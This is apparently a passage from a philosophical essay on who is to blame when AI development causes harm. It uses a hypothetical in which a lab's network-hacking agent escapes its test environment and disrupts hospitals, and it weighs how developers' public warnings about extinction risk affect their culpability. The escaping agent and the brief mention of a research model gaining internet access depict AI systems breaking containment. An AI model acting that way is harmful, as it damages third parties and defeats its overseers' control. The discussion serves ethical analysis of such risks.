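The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes on the two conditions and then applies its policy, testing resumes, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If the board votes directly on whether to resume, it votes no, but the lab is then committed to saying that both conditions hold, that they are sufficient, and that testing must not resume. With three conditions, every director could oppose resuming even though a majority accepts each condition, as in the earlier case of the three reviewers.

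List and Pettit argue that a company must keep its positions consistent to plan, sign contracts and answer to regulators. Majority voting on every issue can't guarantee consistency when the issues are logically connected, so the company must sometimes depart from what most of its members think. Its procedure then produces its view, which is why they regard the judgement as the company's own.

The puzzle shows that a company's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but not that the members are innocent when the company does wrong. Directors 2 and 3 would have let through tests they thought unsafe, and either could have demanded a direct vote or resigned. List himself allows that someone might be to blame for a decision they didn't vote for.

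A better case for blaming companies comes from disasters in which many people were each slightly careless. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the loss. If the law had treated the company itself as a possible culprit, there would have been someone to hold responsible. List warns that this isn't a proof, because wanting a culprit doesn't mean there is one. Nobody is to blame for a freak stampede in which neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong. The ferry company differs from the pedestrians because it could have noticed and corrected its own sloppiness.

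List also proposes requiring powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show, before they get a licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. An AI company, for example, might have to show that test results reach the people who can stop a release.

### Whether the company's guilt clears its staff

According to Garrett (1989), French and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane hold that some of a company's responsibility cannot be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. He notes that this view is politically appealing because it would give critics of business a legitimate target for their outrage and let defenders of business insist that individual managers were innocent.

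The thesis doesn't actually imply that the managers are innocent. It implies only that blame for the company's act doesn't automatically become blame for each member, which leaves open what each member did. List thinks that people can be individually to blame if they knowingly and voluntarily did any of three things:

- carried out the company's decisions, as managers and officials do
- authorised them, as directors, owners, shareholders or even regulators may do
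- designed the organisation, as founders do

This covers Lab A's test leader, its board, and whoever created a procedure that let a test start without a completed checklist. It barely applies to the retired teacher with forty shares, who has an authorising role on paper but knew nothing about the test. List sees no reason to expect the individuals' blame to add up to the company's.

Another objection is that blaming companies would commit us to giving them rights. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote* argues that if companies meet Pettit's requirements for moral agency, they should have the vote in a liberal democracy. One reply draws on List, who thinks that the rights a being has because it matters for its own sake require at least the potential for conscious experience, which companies almost certainly lack. Companies should therefore have rights only where this is useful to people.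 This seems right, since a company can understand a safety rule without having a life that a vote would protect.

The three labs together are not a group agent, because they have no shared procedure for reaching judgements. They would become more like one if they set up a joint body with the power to write testing rules, and people could then blame that body for lax rules. Awkwardly, this means rivals can avoid collective blame by refusing to organise. Some of French's critics add that aggregates and conglomerates differ only in degree, and an industry with trade associations and shared standards does seem to fall between them.

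The public isn't a group agent either, but the state is one of List's standard examples of one. When the legislature let the inspection bill lapse, the state may have done something blameworthy, but it doesn't follow that each citizen did.

### Taking part in a joint project

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz starts from what individuals intend. He argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do, or a harm that they cause, is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference that person made. This is because people who share a project express their own will through one another's acts. He does not hold participants accountable for acts outside any plausible version of the shared goal, or for unintended consequences that the group could not reasonably have expected.

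Inside Lab A, this covers anyone who saw the agent as something "we" were building. An engineer who wrote one small component is responsible for the outage even if the agent would have escaped without it, provided that people could reasonably have expected an escape. The university researcher's public warning a year earlier makes that hard to deny. The lab's cook is a different case, because people in large companies mostly just intend to earn a wage, as Collins and de Haan (2021) note in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, citing the philosopher Kendy Hess.

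Kutz's principle is harder to apply to rival labs, because they share an aim but not a plan. All three want the most capable agents, but each wants to have them first, so if Lab A succeeds, Lab B fails. In 1990, John Searle described a similar case in which business school graduates each believe that they will serve humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests, and that the others will do the same. Searle denied that they have a collective intention unless they have made a pact to help humanity this way. The labs also lack a shared intention on Michael Bratman's account, because it requires each party to intend that they act together through plans that fit together, and the labs' plans are meant to defeat one another.

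So Lab B isn't responsible for Lab A's outage merely because it was in the same race. It would be responsible for what the labs did together. If the three had agreed to lobby against the inspection bill and divided up the legislators, each would be accountable for the whole campaign, including the meetings it didn't attend. Researchers at different labs who publish methods for one another to build on are a borderline case, since some of them see the field as a common enterprise. Most of the public has no such shared project. For example, a person who uses Lab A's product to plan a holiday isn't taking part in the testing of hacking agents.

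Under Kutz's principle, members can't shift blame onto the group, because each participant answers for the whole. Collins and de Haan think this makes people answer for too much. They imagine three siblings who set out to protect the youngest from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up, which the others neither expected nor would have approved. On Kutz's view, all three are to blame for the beating, although he would allow that they are to blame to different degrees. Kutz also holds someone who shyly follows looters into a broken shop answerable for the same things as someone who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. And if I am to blame because the group expresses my will, it is odd to blame me for everything when my attitudes only roughly match the group's.

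### Blame that grows with the connections between people

Collins and de Haan separate the *scope* of blame (what someone is to blame for) from its *degree* (how much they are to blame for it). Someone might be to blame only for their own part in a genocide, which is a narrow scope, and still be to blame to an extreme degree.

When a group does harm, a member's scope could cover only their own contribution, their own and some of other people's, or everything the group did. Collins and de Haan call these the Portion, Overlap and Full Scope principles, and associate the first with Lewis and the last with Kutz. They think that each principle is right for some groups, depending on how closely three factors connect the members:

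- **Shared intention** ranges from acting wholly for the group's reasons to merely having the same goal, as motorists do when they all prefer to travel by car.
- **Influence** is the effect that people have on one another's contributions. It includes influence that someone could reasonably have used to stop another person but didn't.
- **Common knowledge** is awareness of those intentions and that influence. In its strictest form, I know that you know that I know, and so on. In a large company it may only be that people there generally know.

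Each person is to blame for the whole if all three connections are as strong as possible, and only for their own part if all three are absent. The number of people doesn't matter in itself, though large groups usually have weaker connections.

Lab A's test team is small, follows one plan and talks every day, so its members' scopes overlap heavily. A junior employee in another building has a much smaller scope. Collins and de Haan point out that many large companies try to keep junior staff ignorant of the harm they do, which reduces what those staff are to blame for. Their ignorance does not excuse the managers who keep them ignorant.

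The competing labs have little shared intention, as Kutz's principle also suggested, but they influence one another a great deal. Suppose Lab A brings its test forward because Lab B has announced a release date, and Lab B then skips its own check to stay ahead. Each lab has contributed to the other's haste and is partly to blame for it. Lab C might also be partly responsible for Lab B's failure if Lab C's engineers knew that Lab B had an open connection and could have fixed the problem with a phone call.

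Suppose Lab A's chief executive tells a conference, with the heads of Labs B and C in the front row, that all three labs are racing and that none will slow down unless the others do. Before the speech, each may have privately suspected that the others were hurrying because of them. Now they all know it, and each knows that the others know it. No lab can later claim it didn't know its own speed was pushing its rivals to cut corners. Public declarations like this therefore increase common knowledge, and on Collins and de Haan's view they make each lab responsible for more.

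The effect has limits. The speech makes the labs' *influence* on one another common knowledge, but it doesn't give them a shared plan, so it doesn't make each lab answerable for everything the others do. Nor can it create knowledge of something false. If Lab C wasn't racing at all, the speech spreads a mistake, and the main effect may be to push Lab C into a race. The speech also bears on scope and not directly on degree. (Whether openly declaring a danger makes a developer more or less culpable for its own conduct is a separate question.)

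Collins and de Haan's account of how blameworthy each member of a group is seems less convincing. They imagine Willing Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does. He can't be as blameworthy for helping to steal a wallet as for helping with a genocide, even if he is to blame for the whole theft and only a small part of the genocide. They conclude that the group's harm sets a range of blameworthiness, and that a person's own conduct and state of mind determine their place in it. Their example ranges, which they admit are invented, are 1 to 20 for the theft and 2,000 to 3,000 for the genocide.

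A high minimum degree of blame works for genocide, where the participants usually know roughly what they are part of, but it works badly for accidents. If a slightly careless contractor helped to cause an AI disaster that killed a million people, the minimum would make the contractor far more blameworthy than the most malicious thief. It would also give Lab A's staff a higher range of blame than Lab B's for the same skipped check. The size of the harm people foresaw, or should have foreseen, is a better guide to their degree of blame than the size of the harm that happened.

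On this theory, most members of the public are to blame only for their own small part, if they did anything wrong at all. Collins and de Haan accept that a crowd or a company can also be to blame as a group, but they treat the group's blame as separate from its members' blame. Blaming the group neither implies that any member is guilty nor clears any of them.

### Strangers who ought to act together

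So far, members of a group have answered for more than their own conduct only when the group had some organisation, shared purpose or connection. In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people could sometimes be morally responsible. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, retells her best-known case with a few changes. Passengers in a subway car see a bully beating a defenceless person. He is too strong for any one of them to tackle safely, and although two could stop him, nobody moves.

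Held thought that we can blame strangers like these for failing to act as a group when it is obvious what they need to do. If it isn't obvious, they may not be to blame for failing to take the right action, but they may still be to blame for not organising themselves to decide on one. And if the collection is to blame, so is every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. But List quotes her as saying that the responsibility of an organised group doesn't imply the responsibility of any particular member, because the group also includes a method for making decisions.

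In a later essay, Held wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is "distributed" among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because the responsibility of people who calmly watch someone drown isn't divided among them. This fits Nozick's remark about the bucket.

Schmid raises a harder problem about what each passenger is to blame for. No passenger could have overpowered the bully alone, and none had a duty to risk their life by trying. Each should have tried to rally the others, but not doing so is an individual failure, whereas Held wanted to blame the group for failing to act. Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, while they all avoid her eyes. She belongs to the group that failed to act but isn't to blame, so the group's blame can't pass to every member. Schmid thinks that the failure belongs to all of them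 if they were jointly aware of what was happening, but that the blame falls on those who refused to help.

The competing labs resemble the subway passengers more than the public does. There are only three labs, their leaders know one another, and some of what they should do is obvious, such as agreeing not to test a hacking agent behind a barrier that no one has checked. If they never discuss such an agreement, Held's argument gives a reason to blame them as a group. Under Schmid's correction, a lab that seriously proposed the agreement and got no answer would not share the blame.

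Slowing the race is harder, because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Schmid discusses an example by Sara Rachel Chant in which three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up a last sip of water, but the first to lower a gun may cause a massacre. Chant concludes that the three are responsible together although none is responsible individually. The example fits labs in a race less well, because each lab chose to enter the race and can offer to slow down if the others do, which is much less dangerous than lowering a gun.

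Held's argument applies to the general public only in unusual cases. Subway passengers see the same attack and can speak to one another. Members of the public see different reports about AI, disagree about what they mean, and have no obvious joint action to take. Some might still be to blame for failing to organise, but only those who understood the danger and had a realistic way to help.

### Which theory fits which group

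| Theory | One AI company | Competing companies | The general public | Who is individually to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Not as a group | Not as a group | Not as a group | Each person, for their own conduct only |
| French, List and Pettit | Yes | Only if they create a joint decision-making body | No, though the state can be to blame | Those who knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what the company did |
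| Kutz | Yes, through those who share its project | Only for what they plan together | No | Each participant, for the whole |
| Collins and de Haan | Yes, with large overlaps in close teams | Partly, because they influence one another | Hardly | Each person, for their own part and some of other people's |
| Held, with Schmid's correction | Not needed, since the company is organised | Yes, for failing to take obvious joint steps | Rarely | Those who did nothing to get the group to act |

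The group-agent theory fits Lab A best. It explains why the lab would still owe the hospitals an apology if everyone on the test team had resigned, and it lets us blame the test leader as well. Collins and de Haan's account is better for the competing labs, because it holds each lab responsible for the haste it provokes in its rivals without treating them all as one organisation. On Held's account, the labs are also responsible for never trying to agree on joint precautions.

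Lewis is closest to the truth about the public. "We all let it happen" is false of a nurse who had never heard of agent testing, though it may be true of a legislator who had read the inspection bill, thought it necessary, and didn't turn up to the vote.

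## Whether openly declaring the danger lowers or raises a developer's culpability

In the hospital case, nobody at Lab A told the public beforehand that its agents could hurt people. Leaders of real AI companies have been much more open. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought a machine might wipe us out without wishing us any harm, much as we kill bacteria when we wash our hands. That June he told an interviewer that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, according to Galef (2015) in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

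In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk that AI would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", as Fortune (2023) reported. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He and Altman also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

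On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X, drawing more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026). Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out his narrower argument that the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

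Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems want what their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), Marks was writing in a personal capacity and said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

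### Four kinds of declaration

Suppose Lab A had posted this a month before its test: "We are training an agent to break into computer networks. It might get out and damage real systems. We think hospitals will be safer if defenders have such an agent before criminals do. We will stop if it reaches a live server." Each sentence is a different kind of declaration, and real companies have made all four kinds.

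| Kind | What the company tells people | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What it is trying to build | Amodei writes that he founded Anthropic to build AI carefully and make the whole industry safer |
| Risk | What might go wrong | Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% |
| Justification | Why it is right to build anyway | Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible |
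| Conditional commitment | What would make it stop | Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop" |

The examples from Amodei come from his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model.

After the outage, Lab A could not say that the agent's hacking skill surprised it or that it had never thought of the danger, because its post had declared both the aim and the risk. The post's justification would give outsiders an argument to check, but publishing a bad argument would not make it any better. The promise to stop would give hospitals something to rely on, and breaking it would be a further wrong.

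People often treat a company's frankness about a danger as a justification for creating it. Marks's two reasons show how easily this happens. Commercial pressure explains why a company keeps building but doesn't justify it. Fear of a worse competitor could justify building, if the facts support that fear.

### Whether the company made a threat

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes Hubinger's and Marks's posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that company representatives had said they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction and had declared no interest in stopping.

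In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose a factory owner tells his workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. If higher union wages would make the factory lose money and he would close it for that reason, he is warning them. If he would rather keep it open, but tries to frighten them out of voting yes by saying he will close it, he is threatening them. Someone who makes a threat says he will cause a bad result, and he says it to change what the other person does.

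Hubinger asked for nothing and did not make anyone's survival depend on what his readers did, so he made no threat by Nozick's test. Neither post expressed a lack of interest in stopping. A company would come closer to a threat if it told a government, "Slow all of us down, or we will race ahead." Even that would be a threat only if the company meant to race *because* the government had refused, to make the government worse off for refusing. If the company would race anyway for its own reasons, it would only be telling the government what to expect.

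But clearing Anthropic of making a threat doesn't clear it of much. The university researcher who warned about escaping agents had no hand in the danger she described, whereas a builder that warns of a danger it created is also confessing. A man who tells his neighbours that he keeps dynamite in the cellar and that it might go off hasn't threatened them, but they still have good reason to be furious.

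Newport's better argument doesn't depend on the word "threat". He thinks most of the danger comes from a narrow kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and that run for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue. If he is right, the companies lack an adequate justification for the risk, which would make them reckless. He doesn't believe such agents could become superintelligent, so his charge concerns a much smaller disaster than the one Hubinger fears. His charge also fits the hospital case better.

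### The case that candour lowers blame

The argument that a candid builder is less to blame goes like this:

1. Hiding a danger from the people it threatens wrongs them, in addition to the wrong of exposing them to it.
2. A builder who declares the danger does not hide it.
3. People who know about a danger can prepare for it, and governments can regulate it.
4. So a candid builder wrongs people less than the same builder would by keeping quiet, and will probably harm them less too.

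The point about deception is hard to dispute. If Lab A's managers had believed that an agent might escape but told the hospitals that their systems were safe, the families would have a complaint about the lie as well as the harm.

Openly declaring a danger lowers a builder's blame more when the warning is specific enough to help people prepare. A hospital that learned that agents under test can reach live servers through a contractor's connection could print its drug charts every night, but it could do nothing with a 10% chance of human extinction. A builder that publishes an alarming percentage and keeps its test reports private is therefore withholding the more useful information. Axios urged readers to take the September warnings seriously but admitted that they were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". The Fortune reporter who counted the views of Coxon's post complained that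 yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

Warnings sometimes lead politicians to act. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence because "the very people building this technology admit" the danger (Fortune, 2026). Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks the warnings have mostly had the opposite effect. Tobacco companies fought regulation by demanding more research into harms that scientists had already found. AI executives, he argues, draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes by talking about harms that haven't happened yet. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated their language about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she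 pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence suggests a link, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because tobacco companies never gave a senator grounds for banning their product, as the AI developers' warnings did for Sanders.

If Lab A warns the public about the danger and then lobbies against the bill to inspect test environments, its warning deserves little credit. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses Anthropic of having lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei's November essay, however, calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. An outsider could settle part of this dispute by comparing what Anthropic asks for in public with the amendments it sends to legislators.

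### The case that candour raises blame

The opposite argument is just as short:

1. Knowingly taking a serious risk is worse than failing to notice it.
2. A builder who declares a serious risk believes that the risk exists.
3. The builder takes the risk anyway.
4. So, unless it has an adequate justification, the builder is reckless, where an unaware builder would be at most negligent.

The risks that builders have declared are serious. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Hubinger's estimate is ten thousand times that, and a bridge failure would not kill everyone. His figure covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure the risk that Anthropic itself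 adds, and Amodei would say that Anthropic reduces the total. Still, a builder who accepts such a figure can hardly argue that the danger was too small to need a justification.

But this argument blames the builder for what it believes, and the declaration is only evidence of that belief. If Lab A's chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance of a fatal escape and runs the test anyway, he is equally reckless whether he tells a journalist the figure or writes it only in his diary. Telling the journalist only makes his culpability easier to prove.

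This matters in practice, because if we treat the admission as the offence, companies will learn not to admit things. Coxon wrote that many executives already soften their wording for the press and express more fear in private. (How ordinary people and courts in fact treat such admissions is a separate question, and a lawsuit that nonprofits filed in California in November 2026 relies partly on company leaders' own warnings.)

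Declaring a danger can add to blame indirectly, by removing excuses for later failures. Someone who has announced that a bridge might fall has less excuse than anyone else for not inspecting it. If Lab A had published its post and still skipped the check on its outside connections, we would rightly blame it more for skipping the check.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* also suggests that some executives and researchers say AI could kill everyone without quite believing it. Its example is Altman's remark about great companies, in which he expressed no grief or horror and no urge to prevent the disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this a "missing mood". Perhaps such people accept the arguments in the abstract, or like to sound visionary. If so, their words are weak evidence of recklessness. But if a builder has told the public that his product might kill everyone, it is not much of a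 defence to say that he never considered whether he meant it.

### Notice is not consent

Lab A could not fairly tell the patients' families that the patients had accepted the risk because it had published a warning a month earlier. A skier who reads an avalanche sign and skis past it accepts the risk because he understands the danger, could turn back, and chooses to go on. The patients may never have seen Lab A's post, and even if they had, they could hardly have avoided hospitals that use computers.

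David Hume made a similar point about governments in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He rejected the view, held by some philosophers, that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He said this was like claiming that a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying on board, even though he was carried on asleep and would drown if he left. People who hear that AI might kill everyone have even less choice, because they have nowhere to go to escape the danger.

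American law requires companies to disclose their risks before they sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that for Anthropic and OpenAI these may include existential risks. Someone who reads the disclosure and buys shares accepts a risk to their own money, but this doesn't mean that a neighbour who bought nothing, and would die in the same disaster, has consented to the danger. Chatbot users who click "I agree" accept only that it may give wrong answers.

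An informed vote by a legislature would come closest to public consent. Coxon's complaint that companies should not decide alone and Amodei's call for legislation both point toward this. Even such a vote would give no say to people in other countries, whom a disaster of this size would also harm. And asking for rules doesn't give a company permission to proceed in the meantime.

A builder that warns the public can answer the complaint "You hid this from us", but not "You had no right to risk our lives". To answer the second complaint, it needs a justification, which has to be stronger the more people it endangers without their agreement.

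### Four builders compared

The two arguments about candour seem to conflict only because they compare the candid builder with different people. Suppose four builders run the same dangerous test, with the same open connection and no adequate justification.

| Builder | What it believed and said | Culpability for the test | Culpability for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware and candid | Believed its agent might escape and said so | Reckless | None |
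| Aware and silent | Believed the same and kept it quiet | Reckless | Yes, since it hid a known danger |
| Unaware and candid | Found no danger and published exactly what it had checked | Negligent if a reasonable builder would have checked more, otherwise blameless | None |
| Unaware and silent | Never looked and said nothing | Negligent, or worse if it avoided looking on purpose | Some, if it let people assume that it had looked |

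A developer that knows about a danger is more culpable than one that doesn't, but admitting the danger makes it less culpable than concealing it would. Keeping quiet can't make a developer that already knows innocent, so it does better to speak. Critics who say that a company "condemns itself" by admitting a danger are comparing it with an ignorant company. The fairer comparison is usually with a rival that has seen the same evidence and says nothing.

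It is harder to compare the aware and candid builder with one that deliberately avoided learning about the danger. The second builder chose to remain ignorant, and it deprived everyone, including its own staff, of a warning. I see no good reason to blame it less than the candid one.

The table also holds the test fixed, which makes ignorant builders look better than they should. In real life, a builder who knows about a danger can do something about it. If Lab A had believed that its agent might escape and had therefore checked the connections, as Lab C did, it would have saved four lives. Knowing about a danger makes a builder more culpable only if the builder carries on regardless.

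### The builder who sincerely thinks building is right

A builder might know the danger, declare it, and sincerely believe building is right. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman would doubt that such a person is to blame at all, even if he is mistaken and millions die.

Their argument extends the one about John and the unread sign from ignorance of facts to ignorance of right and wrong. Rosen imagines a slaveholder in the ancient Near East who treats people terribly but has never encountered the idea that slavery is wrong. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him if nobody could have expected him to see that it was wrong. As with the sign, he is to blame only if his ignorance came from an earlier act that he *knew* was wrong. Full blame therefore always goes back to a moment of akrasia, or weakness of will, when someone thought "I ought not to do this" and did it anyway. Rosen adds that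 we seldom know enough about other people's minds to be confident that such a moment occurred.

On this view, Amodei would be very hard to blame if his essay describes his reasoning accurately. He writes that he asked himself early on whether to work on AI at all, and concluded that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology and that a careful company could leave the world safer than it would be without that company. If he believes this, he is not acting against his own judgement. Rosen and Zimmerman could blame him only for something earlier, such as refusing to read a counterargument that he knew he ought to read.

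Those who think people are to blame only for doing what they believe is wrong could more easily blame a colleague who thinks the work is wrong but stays for the salary. Coxon seems to have had such people in mind when he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". This view has the uncomfortable result that if two engineers write the same code, the one who worries about it is fully to blame, while the one who never had a doubt is innocent.

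Nomy Arpaly and Matthew Talbert avoid this result by judging the quality of a person's will, meaning how much regard for others their conduct shows. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but finds he can't. Huck's moral opinions are wrong, but he deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a person. By the same reasoning, a slaveholder who sincerely approves of slavery is to blame, because he treats other people's suffering as if it hardly counted. Talbert holds that his victims have grounds for resentment whether or not he knew he was doing wrong.

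On this view, whether sincerity excuses a builder depends on the kind of mistake he has made. If he is wrong about the facts, because good evidence that his company lowers the total risk turns out to be misleading, he may still have cared about everyone's life as much as he should, like a doctor whose well-tested treatment kills a patient. But if he is wrong about what he is entitled to do, and thinks he may gamble with eight billion lives for the sake of wealth, glory or an interesting future, his sincerity is no excuse, because the opinion itself shows how little he values those lives. Axios quoted Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, saying in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Taken literally, the remark sets one man's curiosity against everyone else's survival, though a single remark is weak evidence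 of anyone's character.

I think Arpaly and Talbert have the better account, partly because it fits how we judge recklessness elsewhere. A drunk driver who thinks drink-driving laws are silly is still reckless if he knows that drink slows his reactions. On the usual reading, the Model Penal Code requires him to be aware of the risk but not to agree that taking it is wrong.

Their account still leaves a difficulty with evidence. A belief that one's own company makes the world safer is very convenient for anyone whose fortune depends on the company. We can't see whether a founder holds it because of the evidence or because of the money, but we can look at whether he searched for reasons against it, and at what he gave up when safety and profit conflicted. (Whether it is true that a rival would be worse needs separate treatment.)

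### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

All this assumes that builders mean what they say. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could have valued it at $2 trillion when Hubinger posted his estimate, and many people took the post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Critics also say that the leading companies want regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Amodei has denied a version of this, calling the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie" (Fortune, 2025).

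Decent evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so, as he told Axios' *Scoop*, he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Altman wrote his blog post before OpenAI existed. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, whose companies stood to gain just as much from hype, have called fears of an AI takeover hysterical or overblown. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no AI company to sell, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, Nolan notes.

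Serazio (2026) makes a subtler charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, which none of this evidence addresses. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the fear may be sincere but argues that a sincere warning can still be good advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds capable of answering your emails. He counts the warnings of Coxon and Amodei as part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

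If Serazio is right, that affects blame less than it might seem to, because a hospital can act on an accurate warning whether or not the warning also raised the builder's share price. But if investors and customers trust a builder more because it talks about danger, the builder owes them the care they reasonably took that talk to promise.

Critics who think the warnings are insincere can accuse the executives of deceiving the public, but not of knowingly risking extinction, because that would require the executives to believe that AI could kill everyone. If they do believe it, they may be reckless, but they aren't lying. Newport avoids this problem because he accepts that the fear is sincere but thinks it is mistaken about superintelligence. On his view, the builders resemble Dorfman when his packet contains sugar. Even if they are wrong about the danger, that doesn't excuse exposing people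 to something they think could kill them.

### Promises to stop

A conditional commitment can reduce blame more than any other declaration because it promises a change in conduct, but it is also the easiest to abandon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that the company's more powerful models need, used to commit the company to pausing on its own if necessary. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The Next Web notes that this came a month after Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation.

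A developer that withdraws a promise before its condition arises hasn't broken it, and circumstances can make a promise unwise. But other people may have relied on it. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the pause pledge gave up other jobs for it. In the hospital case, suppose the hospitals put off buying a backup system because Lab A had promised to stop if its agent reached a live server. If Lab A then withdrew the promise, the hospitals would be worse off than if it had never made one. Lab A would owe them prompt and prominent notice, and a good reason.

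On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the organisers cited the dropped pause commitments among their reasons. The signatories include both people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it stopped. Several are moral philosophers, including Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity would hold participants in a shared project accountable for all of it. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the statement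 had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and the share sale raised over $81 billion.

The statement is most convincing as a complaint about trust. If a company wins staff and money by promising special care and then breaks that promise, it commits an extra wrong that a rival who made no such promise does not. The statement is less convincing as a reason to think Anthropic is the worst of the builders, because by the comparison in the table above, a company that ran the same risks and said less about them would be more to blame.

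Amodei's essay appeared twelve days later. He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that outside evaluators now work inside the company. He also says that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between models. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose it if it were using such a public announcement as cover.

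A bigger doubt is whether the delay does much good. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He expected more from a second step, in which Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to speed up its own research. If Anthropic keeps to this as AI takes over more of that research, he thinks it could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. His group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither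 feasible nor desirable.

OpenAI has paused training more than once after its systems exceeded their limits. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company announced it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and that it kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Nolan notes that on 28 August, ten days after that announcement, it began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major run of this kind. It described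 fully rigorous safety arguments, like those in aviation, as a goal.

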